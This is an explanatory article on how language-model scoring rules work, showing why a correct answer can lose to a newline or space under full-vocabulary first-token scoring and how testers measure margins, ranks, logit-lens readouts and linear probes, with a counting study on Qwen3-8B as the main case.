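# Logit competition in full-vocabulary decoding: why a correct answer can lose to a newline or other formatting token

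## How a model's scores become an answer

A large language model is a program that takes in text and gives a numerical score to every piece of text that could come next. To produce writing, other software uses the scores to pick one piece, appends it to the text and runs the model again. People who test a model with questions read its answers from the same scores, and some count the highest-scoring piece as the answer. Under that rule, a correct answer has to outscore the wrong answers and everything else the model could output at that point, such as a line break, a space or a word like "The" that might open a sentence.

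"Logit" is the technical name for a score, and logit competition is this contest between an answer and the rest of the vocabulary. The fullest case study is *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher on why models miscount. Garcia gave 600 counting prompts to Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about eight billion parameters. On all 600, a newline, a space or a punctuation mark outscored every digit. A grader who takes the top-scoring piece of text as the answer would therefore mark all 600 wrong, regardless of how the digits rank against each other.

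### From text to logits

A model processes text as tokens, which come from a fixed list called its vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a digit, a punctuation mark, a space or a newline (the character that ends a line). Models differ in whether the space before a digit is a separate token. Llama 3.2, a family of small open-weight models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens (Tranheden, Ahmed and colleagues, *FlashHead*, 2026), and Qwen3-8B has 151,936.

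Suppose a passage mentions four cats, and the prompt ends with "How many cats are in the passage? Answer:". The correct answer is "4". The answer position is the point just after the colon, where a grader treats the next token as the answer.

Software splits the prompt into tokens, which the model passes through a stack of layers. At each token's position, every layer produces an internal state, a list of numbers that carries what the model has computed from that token and the ones before it. In Qwen3-8B the list has 4,096 numbers. To predict the next token, the model uses only the last layer's state at the last position, here the colon (*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, 2026). Earlier tokens still affect the prediction because the layers have mixed information from them into that state.

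The output head turns this one state into scores. It is a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, each row as long as the state. The logit of a token v is the dot product of its row with the state, which *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gives in the usual notation:

logit(v) = w_v · h

Here h is the state and w_v is the row for v. Their dot product is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In a toy example where the state is (3, 1, −2) and the row for "4" is (4.0, 1.2, −0.8), the logit of "4" is 12.0 + 1.2 + 1.6 = 14.8. If the newline's row is (5.0, 2.0, −0.6), its logit is 15.0 + 2.0 + 1.2 = 18.2. The real computation is the same, but with 151,936 sums of 4,096 products each.

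This step treats answers and other tokens the same way. The newline and "4" each have a row, and both rows are multiplied by the same state. The state has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, so the logits cannot all vary freely, a constraint that *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) states formally. Changing the state usually changes a great many logits at once, while changing the row for "4" changes only the logit of "4".

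### Reading an answer off the scores

Suppose the six highest logits at the answer position are those below, and every other token, including the remaining digits, has a logit under 13.9.

| Token | Logit | Probability among these six | Probability among the digits shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| newline | 18.2 | 58.8% | – |
| space | 17.5 | 29.2% | – |
| "The" | 16.0 | 6.5% | – |
| "5" | 15.1 | 2.7% | 49.0% |
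| "4" | 14.8 | 2.0% | 36.3% |
| "3" | 13.9 | 0.8% | 14.7% |

The probabilities come from a function called softmax. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

p(v) = exp(logit(v)) / Σ exp(logit(u)), with the sum running over every token u

The third column of the table sums over only six tokens to keep the arithmetic short. A real model sums over its whole vocabulary, so its percentages would be a little lower.

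Softmax keeps the tokens in the same order as their logits, because the exponential function turns a larger logit into a larger numerator and every token has the same denominator. It does change the spacing between tokens. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between the two logits. The newline's logit is 3.4 higher than that of "4", so the newline is about 30 times as probable as "4". The logit of "5" is only 0.3 higher than that of "4", so "5" is about 1.35 times as probable as "4".

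Greedy decoding outputs the most probable token at each step. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so software can skip the probabilities and take the largest logit, which is how Tranheden and colleagues define greedy selection. The main alternative is sampling, which draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, that chat systems mostly sample because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. Testers often prefer greedy decoding because the same prompt gives the same output every time. Sampling would still produce "4" in only about one draw in fifty.

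Full-vocabulary scoring takes the highest-scoring token in the whole vocabulary as the model's answer. In the example, that token is the newline, so the grader marks the item wrong.

Restricted scoring first needs an answer set, the tokens that would count as an answer. In the cat example, the set is the digits 1 to 9, while for a multiple-choice question it might be the letters A to D. The grader takes the highest-scoring token in that set. In the cat example that token is "5", so the item is still wrong, but the error is now in counting.

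Raising the logit of "4" from 14.8 to 15.4, with the others unchanged, makes restricted scoring return "4", the correct answer. (In the toy version, changing the first number in the row for "4" from 4.0 to 4.2 raises the logit by this amount.) Full-vocabulary scoring still returns the newline. "4" now has 51% of the probability among the three digits but only 3.5% among all six tokens, and its logit would have to exceed 18.2 for full-vocabulary scoring to return it. The same model, with the same prompt and logits, is therefore marked right or wrong depending on which tokens the grader compares.

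The gap can be very large on real tests. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) report that the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scores 63.1% under the restricted rule and 6.4% under the full-vocabulary rule on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They write both rules as the same maximum taken over two different sets of tokens.

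Taking the first token a model generates and taking the option label with the highest probability are separate rules. At temperature zero, which amounts to greedy decoding, they must agree only if the top token in the whole vocabulary is one of the option labels. If the top token is a newline, the results can differ at any temperature. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark on the morals of fables, compares the two results but treats the comparison as pointless at temperature zero, on the grounds that they must then agree.

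Restricted scoring always returns an answer, even when the whole answer set is improbable. In the original example, the three digits together hold about 5% of the probability, but the restricted rule shows only which digit the model favours if the next token is a digit.

Many benchmark papers describe their rule as comparing log-likelihoods. For one-token answers such as the letters A to D, this picks the same winner as comparing logits, because a token's log-likelihood is the logarithm of its probability, which equals its logit minus a quantity that is the same for every token at that position. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a shared task on Arabic and Islamic culture, uses restricted scoring of this kind, selecting the most probable of the labels A to D as the prediction. For an answer several tokens long, the grader adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and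 the answer's earlier tokens. A newline still cannot win, because the grader compares only the answer options.

### What the scores are for

A newline can outscore the digit a reader expects without the model malfunctioning, because the model is trained to predict the next token in a text. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the model produces probabilities for the next token at each position in a huge body of text, and training adjusts its weights to lower the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

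In the example, the formula gives a loss of 0.53 if the document continues with a newline after "Answer:" and 3.93 if it continues with "4". Whether the logits in the table are good or bad therefore depends on what tends to follow such a prompt in the training text. If a line break usually comes before the answer, ranking the newline first is a good prediction. A grader is looking for the number of cats, but the model's scores estimate what text comes next. The correct count affects that estimate, as do layout, punctuation and habits of phrasing.

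Jurafsky and Martin's textbook shows both ways of turning a model's scores into an answer. To classify the sentiment of a sentence, they end the prompt with "is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative", which is restricted scoring with a two-word answer set. To find out who wrote *The Origin of Species*, they end the prompt with "A:" and look for the most probable tokens in the whole vocabulary, expecting "Charles" and then "Darwin". The second method depends on the prompt making an answer the most likely text to come next. One of the textbook's templates does this by listing the options as (P) and (N) and ending with an open parenthesis, so that a letter is very likely to follow.

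### Base models, chat models and written replies

How a response begins also depends on the kind of model. A base model is trained only to predict the next token, and it continues a prompt as a document might. A chat model, or instruction-tuned model, is further trained on instructions paired with suitable responses, and usually on human preferences between responses. It tends to begin as a reply would. Cappelletti and colleagues give "I believe the answer is A" as a typical case, where the first token is "I" and the answer comes five words later.

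Full-vocabulary and restricted scoring both use the logits at a single position, so both are forms of first-token scoring. The alternative is to let the model generate text and then grade it. Under greedy generation, the software appends the newline to the prompt and runs the model again, producing a new state and new logits. The next token might be "4", in which case a grader who looks for the first number in the reply will mark the item right. It might also start a sentence that reaches the length limit before any number appears. Garcia's basic version of this test allows eight tokens and takes the first integer among them. The prompt, the answer set, the decoding rule and the rule for extracting an answer make up the scoring protocol, and an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without it.

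Base and instruction-tuned models respond differently to the choice between reading an answer from the logits and reading it from the model's text. Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring from Logits*, compared picking a candidate answer from the first step's logits with letting the model write and matching its text to a candidate. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, picking by the logit of each candidate's first token scored 26.8 points higher than writing for the base version of Mistral 7B and 18.3 points lower for the instruction-tuned version. Base models did not gain on every test, but the study plausibly suggests that a weak base model may have trouble producing an answer in the required format, and that its logits can show a preference that its writing does not. *My Answer is C* (2024) concluded that first-token scoring heavily misrepresents what instruction-tuned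 models write. *Look at the Text* (2024) found higher MMLU accuracy from the written answer than from the first token in all four chat models it tested, though for one of them the difference was under half a point.

### Where first-token scoring survives

Developers of base models still rely on candidate scores, because a model early in training may not write usable answers and they need some signal for choosing between training datasets. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate*, studied 26 models of two billion parameters each on 80 tasks in four languages, scoring the classification tasks by the log-likelihood of each option. They also point out that the probability of the correct answer can rise steadily during training while accuracy stays flat, until the answer becomes more probable than its rivals. Similarly, in the cats example, raising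 the score of "4" from 14.0 to 15.0 does not change accuracy under either rule. For small models, they found the probability of the correct answer more informative than accuracy.

Testers of open-weight models, many of them small, use candidate scores for convenience. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a benchmark of everyday knowledge in several languages, ranks four options by log-likelihood to avoid having to decide whether differently worded free-form answers count as the same. Its main experiments also omit the chat template (the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's) because some of the models have none. Some tests of vision-language models, which take an image together with text, use the scores to determine answers in a similar way. Interpretability researchers have a stronger reason to use scores, because they want to connect an internal state to the output it directly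 produces, and this is simpler at a single position, as in Garcia's counting study, than across a reply generated over many steps.

Testers mostly grade the leading models on the text they generate, for two reasons. Many of these models reason before they answer, so the first token after the prompt is a poor guide to the final answer. Outside testers also cannot see the logits of closed models. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of university-level mathematics questions, therefore ranks options by log-likelihood for open-weight models but uses generated text for closed ones. Even partial access is uncommon. In 2025, *MORABLES* could get log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens from OpenAI's GPT-4o, but none from Gemini Flash 2.0 or Claude 3.5.

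## Measuring how far the correct token is from winning

When full-vocabulary scoring marks an item wrong, this shows only that some token outscored the correct one. A tester needs the logits at the answer position to find out which token won, by how much, and whether a wrong answer also outscored the correct one. The tester can get these logits by running the model once on each prompt.

### From saved logits to two margins

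The tester first saves the raw logit of every vocabulary token at the answer position, before the decoding software applies a temperature or discards low-scoring tokens. The prompt should include any chat template. For Qwen3-8B, this produces 151,936 logits per prompt, or about 0.6 megabytes at four bytes each.

The next step is to print the winning token in a form that makes whitespace visible, because the diagnosis depends on which token won. If it is "four", the model has answered and the set of accepted answers is too narrow. If it is a newline, the answer may come one token later. Garcia found that Qwen3-8B, given counting prompts in its chat format, opened with a marker that begins a stretch of reasoning, so the first token was not going to be the answer.

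Then comes the rank. Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Decompilation*, define it as one plus the number of tokens more probable than the correct one. In terms of logits, this is:

rank(correct) = 1 + number of tokens v with logit(v) > logit(correct)

In the cat example, the newline (18.2), the space (17.5), "The" (16.0) and "5" (15.1) all beat the correct "4" (14.8), so its rank is 5. Tied tokens share a rank under this formula. Ties do occur, since much software computes logits in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart.

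The rank mixes wrong answers with tokens that are not answers at all. Two margins separate them:

margin over non-answers = logit(correct) − highest logit outside the answer set

margin over other answers = logit(correct) − highest logit of any wrong answer

For "4", the margin over non-answers is 14.8 − 18.2 = −3.4, and the margin over other answers is 14.8 − 15.1 = −0.3. The −3.4 margin makes the newline about 30 times as probable as "4".

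Log-probabilities give the same margins as logits, so a tester can measure them on a closed model whose provider releases log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens. If the correct token is not among them, the tester knows only that it ranks below 20th and trails the winner by at least as much as the 20th token does.

Full-vocabulary scoring is right only if both margins are positive. The correct token has to beat every other token in the vocabulary, and each of those is either a wrong answer or a non-answer. Restricted scoring needs only the margin over other answers to be positive. Leaving ties aside, there are four cases:

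| Margin over non-answers | Margin over other answers | Full-vocabulary scoring | Restricted scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | right | right |
| negative | positive | wrong | right |
| positive | negative | wrong | wrong |
| negative | negative | wrong | wrong |

The cat example belongs in the bottom row, so deleting the newline would not make the correct answer win. The space would win instead, and if the tester also deleted the space, "The" would win. If all three were deleted, the wrong answer "5" would win.

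*Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (Yao, 2026) uses a single margin over all competitors for diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of a text in any order. This margin is the target token's probability minus that of its largest competitor. The equivalent in logits is the smaller of the two margins, here −3.4. Its sign determines whether greedy decoding outputs the answer, but its value does not show that "5" is also ahead.

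### What the gap between two accuracies measures

For single-token answers, every item in the table that is right under full-vocabulary scoring is also right under restricted scoring, so full-vocabulary accuracy cannot exceed restricted accuracy on the same items. The difference between them is the share of items in the second row, where the correct token outscores every wrong answer but loses to a non-answer. Restricted scoring marks an item wrong exactly when a wrong answer outscores the correct one, regardless of how the non-answers score.

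This breakdown can be calculated from two published accuracies, even without the logits. Cappelletti and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B scores 63.1% on MMLU when restricted to the answer letters and 6.4% with the full vocabulary. The model therefore lost 56.7% of the questions only because a non-answer token outscored the correct letter. On another 36.9%, a wrong letter outscored the correct one.

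The comparison has to use the same prompts, answer position and answer set. If the grader accepts "four" under full-vocabulary decoding but only "4" under the other rule, full-vocabulary accuracy can come out higher.

The inequality can also fail when an answer spans several tokens. Suppose the right count is 12, which Qwen3-8B writes as two tokens, and the model gives "1" a probability of 0.5 and then "2" a probability of 0.6, so "12" has a probability of 0.30. If the single token "9" has a probability of 0.4, greedy decoding correctly writes "12", but a comparison of total log-likelihoods picks "9". The inequality also does not apply to longer replies, where the answer can appear several tokens in.

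### The counting study's accuracies

Garcia ran Qwen3-8B on four tasks with synthetic prompts, using three random seeds of 200 test prompts for each task. In entity counting, the model reads a passage that mentions several kinds of thing and must count one kind. For example, if a passage mentions three cats near a pond, two dogs and three more cats, the number of cats is six. In character counting, the model must count how often a letter occurs. The list-length prompts give a few items followed by "Count:", and the addition prompts look like "3+4=". Every answer is a digit from 1 to 9, so guessing randomly among those digits would score 11.1%.

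Garcia's baseline accuracies, before any change to the model, give the following breakdown for three of the tasks:

| Task | Full-vocabulary accuracy | Restricted accuracy | Lost only to non-answers | A wrong digit outscores the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity counting | 0% | 13.7% | 13.7% | 86.3% |
| List length | 0% | 57.7% | 57.7% | 42.3% |
| Addition | 88.7% | 93.3% | 4.6% | 6.7% |

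In entity counting, newlines, spaces and punctuation marks won on all 600 prompts, but they explain at most 13.7 percentage points of the failure. Deleting every non-digit token from the vocabulary would raise accuracy from 0% to 13.7%. The answers to the other 86.3% of prompts would still be wrong because another digit had a higher logit than the correct one.

Even 13.7% is a weak result for the top-scoring digit, which was right on about 82 of the 600 prompts. The counts were not spread evenly, and 78 prompts had the answer 4, so a program that always output "4" would have scored 13.0%.

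Other runs in the study gave similar results. A larger one, with five seeds of 400 prompts, had 0% full-vocabulary and 16.8% restricted accuracy. Qwen3-14B, a model from the same family with nearly twice as many parameters, scored 11.0% under restricted scoring. An early run with a single seed scored 11.3%, but the preprint describes its scoring rule as the top token of the whole vocabulary in one passage and as the top digit in a table of protocols. The table is more likely correct, since 11.3% is close to chance among nine digits and full-vocabulary accuracy was 0% in the larger runs.

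List length has the same full-vocabulary accuracy as entity counting, but for a largely different reason. On 57.7% of list-length prompts, the correct digit already scored higher than every other digit, so only non-digit tokens could beat it. On the addition task, restricting the choice to digits could add little accuracy, because a digit is the natural continuation of "3+4=" and usually had the highest score in the full vocabulary. For character counting, accuracy was 49.3% when the choice was restricted to digits, and full-vocabulary accuracy could not have been higher than that.

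A negative margin over other answers does not prove that the model failed to count. Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues (*The Unembedding Bottleneck*) and Bai and Mehrotra (*Count Me If You Can*) both recovered counts from the internal states of models that answered wrongly. Bai and Mehrotra also found that the average states for neighbouring large counts were three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring small counts. This could plausibly shrink the margin between neighbouring digits as the count rises, though they did not frame it in terms of margins.

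### Ranks, and why they are not distances

For entity counting, Garcia also gives the rank of the correct digit in the full vocabulary of the unmodified model:

| Correct count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the correct digit | 9 | 24 | 32 | 35 | 62 | 77 | 70 | 81 | 93 |

Each figure summarises between 57 and 78 prompts and is not labelled in the table as a mean or a median. The correct digit is far from the top, but a rank of 93 is still within the top 0.1% of a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens.

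The correct token's rank puts a lower limit on how many non-answers are ahead of it. If "9" has rank 93, 92 tokens are ahead of it. At most eight of them are other digits from the answer set, so at least 84 are non-answers. If "1" has rank 9, the eight tokens ahead of it could be nearly all wrong digits or nearly all formatting tokens. The margins are worth computing too, because the rank alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

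It is tempting to conclude from the table that "9" is ten times as far from winning as "1". Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, give a way to check. They sorted the logits at many positions in ten books and found that the logit falls roughly in line with the logarithm of the rank:

logit at rank r ≈ μ − α ln(r)

Here μ depends on the context, and α was about 1.4 to 1.7 in the trained models. The gap between the winner and the token at rank r is about α ln(r). This is 3.1 to 3.7 logits at rank 9 and roughly double that, 6.3 to 7.7, at rank 93. Moving from rank 2 to rank 1 takes about one logit, while moving from rank 101 to rank 100 takes about 0.015.

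These conversions are rough. Narashiman and colleagues fitted the line to the top 2,000 ranks of ordinary book text, using Qwen models older and smaller than Qwen3-8B, and individual prompts can deviate from it. In the cat example, the conversion predicts a gap of 2.3 to 2.7 logits at rank 5, but the actual gap is 3.4. The estimates are consistent with Garcia's remark that the winning non-digit token led by several logits. When the logits are available, it is better to report the margin itself.

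Ranks look very different in neural decompilation, where a language model tries to reconstruct source code from a compiled program. Mächtle and colleagues tested two decompilation models, with 6.7 and 9 billion parameters, in four combinations of model, input format and benchmark. For each combination, they recorded the rank of the correct token at every position in the original code of 100 functions. The correct token ranked first at 80.9% to 87.5% of positions and in the top five at 93.7% to 97.2%.

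The two settings differ in ways that favour decompilation. Developers trained these models specifically to output code, so there is little doubt about what kind of text comes next. Punctuation is also part of the correct output here. Braces, semicolons and similar tokens had rank 1 at 88.5% of their positions on average, against 76.3% for identifiers such as variable names, which compilation often destroys. Mächtle and colleagues also used teacher forcing, giving the model the correct preceding tokens at each position, so it never had to continue from its own mistakes as it would when writing alone.

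They conclude that greedy decoding does not fail for want of the correct token in the model's predictions. That seems right for most positions, but a place in the top five is not a win, and one wrong token can ruin a program. If the model had an independent 84.5% chance of getting each token right, which is the average rank-1 rate, it would reproduce a 20-token function exactly only about 3% of the time. (A program can be correct without matching the original, so this is not an estimate of how often decompilation works.)

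The same data show that a mean rank can be misleading. In one of the four combinations, the correct token had rank 1 at 80.9% of positions, so the median rank was 1, but the mean was 15.8. At the 4.4% of positions where the correct token fell outside the top ten, its average rank must have been above 300 to raise the mean that much. A tester who reports ranks should give the share at rank 1 and in the top five or ten alongside any average.

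### Tracing the rank through the layers

The ranks above describe the model's final output. To see where in the network the correct token falls behind, researchers apply the output head to the internal states of earlier layers. A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced this technique, the logit lens, in 2020. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe how it works. Each layer adds an update to the state it receives:

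h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ))

The final state is therefore the state at layer ℓ plus the updates from all later layers. The logit lens leaves those updates out:

logit lens at layer ℓ = W · Norm(h(ℓ))

W is the output head, and Norm is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the state just before the output head. This gives a full list of logits for that layer, and a tester can use it to compute the rank and both margins as before.

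Training doesn't require intermediate states to suit the output head, and the logit lens fails on some models. Belrose and colleagues found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, two open-weight models, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. If a prompt ends in "Answer:", that token is the colon, and a tester could easily mistake this echo for a formatting token outscoring the correct one.

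Even where the lens gives sensible output, it systematically favours some tokens over others. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias as the KL divergence between the average token probabilities of the lens and those of the final layer. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was about 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters differed from one with 12 billion by only 0.0068 bits. If a newline appears to become less likely between two layers, part of the change may come from the lens.

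Their alternative, the tuned lens, first translates the state into the form that the final layer uses:

tuned lens at layer ℓ = logit lens of (A(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))

Each layer has its own matrix A(ℓ) and vector b(ℓ). Training adjusts them to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities, while the model stays fixed. The tuned lens had much lower bias and predicted the final output better. A lens that Belrose and colleagues trained on the base model LLaMA also worked well on Vicuna, a chat model built from it, so a tester comparing a base model with its chat version may not need to train two lenses.

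The tuned lens is poorly suited to finding an answer that the model never outputs. It is trained to match the model's own final output, so if the model ranks a newline first, an accurate tuned lens should tend to do the same. Garcia tried a closely related method, which maps each layer's states to final-layer states and then reads off the digit. It got 25.0% on four possible counts, which is chance. We would expect this result even from an accurate map, because the final state itself favours the wrong digits, so it adds little evidence about whether the count is present in earlier layers.

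Early layers also tend to favour common tokens whatever the question. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four models continuing Wikipedia passages. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, but only 33% at the last. Almost 80% of the first-layer predictions had changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues report checks that they take to rule out the lens as the source of this pattern. The checks matter because the best way for a lens to match the final output from an uninformative state is to predict common tokens. Whether the pattern comes from the model or the lens, a comma ranked first at layer 2 is weak evidence about why a comma wins at the end.

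Their results on multiple-choice questions correspond closely to the two margins. With four worked examples in the prompt, the valid options rose to the top of the ranking within roughly the first half of the layers, and the later layers determined which option ranked first. The margin over non-answers therefore becomes positive first, and the margin over other answers settles later.

An experiment that did not depend on the lens supported this. Gupta and colleagues copied the internal state from a sentiment question into the same layer of a run on an MMLU question. After a copy in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, but after a copy in a late layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". Qwen3-8B never completed the first of these stages on the 600 entity-counting prompts, since a non-digit still ranked above every digit at the end.

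### Two incompatible sets of ranks

In the counting study, Garcia also uses the logit lens at layer 35 and reports a median rank of 55,980 for the correct digit in entity counting, more than a third of the way down the vocabulary. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, which the preprint numbers from 0, and it labels layer 35 the final output. No later layers change the result, so the lens should reproduce the model's real logits there. The ranks of 9 to 93 are supposed to describe those same logits, but they are at least 600 times smaller.

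Garcia does not reconcile the two, and a web summary of the study repeats 55,980 without mentioning the smaller ranks. The addition task gives good reason to doubt the large ranks. The lens put the correct digit at rank 21,186 in the unmodified model, which Garcia attributes to many tokens having similar logits. But full-vocabulary scoring marked 88.7% of the addition prompts right, so the correct digit had rank 1 on those prompts and the median rank must be 1. The figure cannot be a mean either, because the other 11.3% of prompts would need an average rank of about 187,000, and the vocabulary has only 151,936 tokens.

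Either the lens measurements used quite different prompts, or the model's final state was read incorrectly. In Transformers, a widely used software library, the list of internal states begins with the input embeddings, so entry 35 for this model is the state before the last layer, which is easy to mistake for the final state. It is also easy to leave out the final normalisation, which would change the tokens' ranking. Whether either error occurred here is a guess, but a tester can catch both by checking that the lens at the last layer returns the model's own logits.

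Another measurement in the preprint also supports the smaller ranks. On 400 prompts that mixed counting, arithmetic and random text, the correct digit had an average probability of 0.9% and an average rank of about 8. A token at rank r can have a probability of at most 1/r, because the r − 1 tokens ranked above it are at least as probable, so the limit at rank 55,980 is 0.0018%, well below the 0.9% average. The prompts were different and a few high values could have raised the average probability, but 9 to 93 is the better-supported range for the model's actual output.

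A median lens rank can also hide differences between seeds. After Garcia fine-tuned the model's attention layers, the median rank over three seeds fell from 55,980 to 1, which suggests that the correct digit now usually won. For one seed, however, the rank fell only from 54,332 to 838. The preprint's abstract gives both results, while the web summary gives only the median.

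## Testing whether the model holds the correct answer internally

Garcia's central claim is that Qwen3-8B holds the correct count internally but fails to output it. Other researchers make similar claims about logic, arithmetic and speech. These claims often combine three statements that need separate tests.

Saying that a model holds the correct answer internally can mean any of three claims. The weakest is that the answer is decodable, meaning that a probe, a small model that the tester trains, can predict it from the internal state. Another is that the model's own logits rank the correct token above the other candidates. The strongest is that the model uses the information, so changing it in the internal state would change the reply.

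A model that always ranks "4" above every other digit will rank the correct digit highest whenever a passage mentions four cats, without counting the cats. A probe can also find information that has no effect on the output.

### Training and testing a probe

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state:

ĉ = w · h + b

Here h is the model's state at one layer and position, ĉ is the predicted count, w is the weights and b is a constant. The tester runs the model on prompts with known answers, saves h for each prompt, fits w and b to some of the prompts, and measures the error on the rest. The language model itself stays unchanged.

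For Qwen3-8B the probe has 4,096 weights, so with 800 training prompts many sets of weights would fit perfectly, and most of them would do badly on new prompts. Ridge regression discourages this by penalising large weights. It minimises

Σ(c − ĉ)² + λ‖w‖²

where c is the true count and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Garcia fitted a probe of this kind to layer 2 at the answer position. On test prompts with counts from 1 to 9, its predictions were off by 0.18 on average, and rounding them to the nearest whole number gave the right count 96.0% of the time.

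The R² of this probe was 0.993. R² compares the probe's squared error with the error from always guessing the average count, c̄:

R² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than the constant guess scores 0. A worse one has a negative score.

An R² close to 1 can still leave sizeable errors when the answers are spread out. Garcia's layer-by-layer probes used the counts 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 in equal numbers, which have a variance of about 14.5. With an R² of 0.977, the typical error is therefore 0.58, and if the errors are roughly normal, rounding the probe's output to the nearest whole number would give the wrong count about four times in ten. With an R² of 0.997, the typical error is 0.21, and rounding would fail about 2% of the time.

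For yes-or-no questions, testers often report the AUC instead. This is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The form of the probe also matters. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tried to predict the first digit of three-digit sums such as 327+471 from the states of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. A linear probe like the one above did poorly. A circular probe, which projects the state onto a plane and takes the digit from the angle, reached over 90% in the last layers:

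digit = (10 / 2π) · atan2(w₁ · h, w₂ · h)

On this scale, 9 and 0 are neighbours, as 12 and 1 are on a clock face. A classifier with separate weights for each digit did about as well. One failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the answer.

### Controls for a high score

A high score on new prompts means that the state contains either the answer or something correlated with it.

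The easiest control is to shuffle the answers among the prompts and retrain the probe, which should then score about zero. Garcia did this 200 times and got an average R² of −0.042, with a maximum of 0.045, so the scores on the unshuffled answers don't come from thousands of weights fitting noise. But shuffling also breaks the link between the answers and other properties of the prompt, so if longer passages contain more cats, a probe that only detects length will still pass.

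Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to test whether a probe is memorising. The tester gives each distinct input an arbitrary label, such as a random number for each animal name, and keeps it the same in training and testing. There is no rule to find, so a probe can do well only by memorising. If it scores as well on this task as on the real one, its score on the real task is little evidence about the model.

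An input-only baseline tries to predict the answer from features of the text, such as its length, without using the model's states. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) used several in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller relative of Qwen3-8B, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had one edit that made them invalid. A probe on the model's states separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.964, compared with 0.759 for word overlap between the conclusion and the premises and 0.642 for a separate text-encoding model.

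A probe retrained on prompts without the premises still reached 0.817, which means much of the signal came from the conclusion alone, perhaps because a negated sentence often sounds less plausible. The premises mattered most when the edit swapped the roles of two things and kept the same words. On those items the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, which is much better evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with the premises.

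Testing on held-out templates guards against a probe that learns the phrasing of the prompts. Villuri and colleagues used logic problems with 30 underlying structures. They trained the probe on 29 and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. They also chose the layer using only the training structures. Picking the layer with the best test score would have inflated the result.

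Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, often writes fluent sentences when a recording contains only noise or music, although the correct output is the token that ends the transcript. In *The Null Token Knows*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate speech from non-speech using the state at the first position after Whisper's fixed opening tokens. Probes on the state after the first decoder layer reached an AUC of 1.00 in all six versions of Whisper. Probes on the state before that layer performed at chance, as did probes with shuffled labels.

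However, the speech and non-speech clips came from different collections of recordings, and clips from the same collections appeared in both training and testing. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise the collections. Borodin and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the signal would hold for new sources.

### A count, or something that goes with it

In the counting study, Garcia's layer-by-layer probes used states averaged over every mention of the animal in question. The R² was 0.977 at layer 0, peaked at 0.997 at layer 3 and was still 0.992 at layer 35. If the model works out the count step by step, it is odd that a probe can predict it so well at layer 0.

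Passage length is an obvious possible confound. The prompts combine six counts with four passage lengths, three levels of distractors (similar animals that should not be counted) and three spacings, with 20 prompts for every combination. The chosen length therefore can't predict the count. But if the generator adds the cats to a passage of the chosen length, the total number of tokens rises with the count. Garcia reports no baseline regression on total length and the number of animal mentions, which would have tested this.

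Because the probe is given the average of the states at the mentions, it could also score well even if the total never reaches the answer position. Suppose the state at each mention records only how many cats have appeared so far. With n cats, these tallies average (n + 1)/2, so the probe can recover n by doubling the average and subtracting one. A high score would then show only that the model keeps a running tally. The mentions also come before the question, so the states there cannot depend on which animal the question is about.

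The results at the answer position are stronger, because the output head uses that position. R² there was 0.960 at layer 0 and about 0.99 from layer 2 onwards. The rounded prediction was correct on 98.7% of the 600 prompts in the main comparison, compared with 13.7% under restricted scoring.

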